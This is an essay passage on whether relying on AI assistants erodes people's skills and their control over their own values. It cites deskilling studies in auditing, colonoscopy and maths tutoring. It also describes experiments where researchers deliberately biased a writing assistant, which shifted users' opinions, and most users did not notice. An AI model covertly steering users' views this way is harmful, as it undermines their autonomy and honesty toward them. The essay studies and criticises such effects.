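In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that people can lose autonomy in one area of life while keeping it in others. Autonomy in each area requires both authentic values and competence (the ability to make informed judgments).

Competence can suffer as soon as someone starts using AI. People can see when a shovel is broken, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan. But a language model's bad advice reads just like its good advice, so users get no signal that they should stop relying on it and think for themselves. As a result, they may trust it too much or too little.

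The evidence for a decline over time comes mostly from professional work. Buijsman and colleagues report that finance professionals who relied on decision software said they knew less about their customers and were less able to do the work without it. Auditors who had mainly used audit software did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another study, students gave better feedback on each other's work with AI prompts, but the quality dropped when researchers removed the prompts. This shows dependence more than a loss of skill, since the students may never have had the skill.

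A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provides more direct evidence from Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

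In a randomised experiment on learning, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to Cosmos Institute, the students scored 48% higher on the practice problems but 17% lower on an exam without it. A second version, which gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers, largely avoided this harm. So the effect depends on which part of the work the AI does. Students who got the answer skipped the step they were meant to practise, as Ana does when she lets the assistant do the weighing.

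None of these studies tested judgment about one's own life. Doctors look for growths many times a day, and there is a right answer each time, so their skill is easy to measure and perhaps quick to fade. People make few decisions as large as Ana's and rarely learn how the alternative would have gone. They may have less skill to lose, and they also get practice from talking to friends, reading novels and living with earlier choices. Mill's claim about the muscle is plausible here, but nobody has shown it. A direct test would have people think through a friend's dilemma without AI, before and after a year of heavy or light AI use. Judges who didn't know which group each person was in would rate how well that person identified what was at stake.

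Some losses would also be harmless. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if the programmer and the AI together write better code than before. They worry more about people losing control of their values.

In one experiment, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that researchers had biased towards one side. Their texts leaned towards the assistant's view, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, compared with 30% when it didn't. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. Both experiments used systems built to be biased and tested people soon afterwards, so they don't show that ordinary assistants cause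 lasting changes.

They do show how a change could escape notice. Buijsman and colleagues hold that a change in people's values is authentic only if they can at least become aware of it, because otherwise they can't ask whether it fits who they are. This seems too strict if it covers everything people absorb from their parents and friends without noticing. But people can usually guess later where such influences came from, because they know what their parents were like, whereas Ana may have no idea what her assistant tends to favour.

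A person who stops using an AI assistant may regain a skill she lost by relying on it. In the first month, she might find that small decisions take her all evening, then get better at them with practice. She would have more trouble noticing that two years of its advice had led her to care more about a steady income, because she would be judging that change by her new values. Her old diary or her sister might be a better guide than her own judgment.
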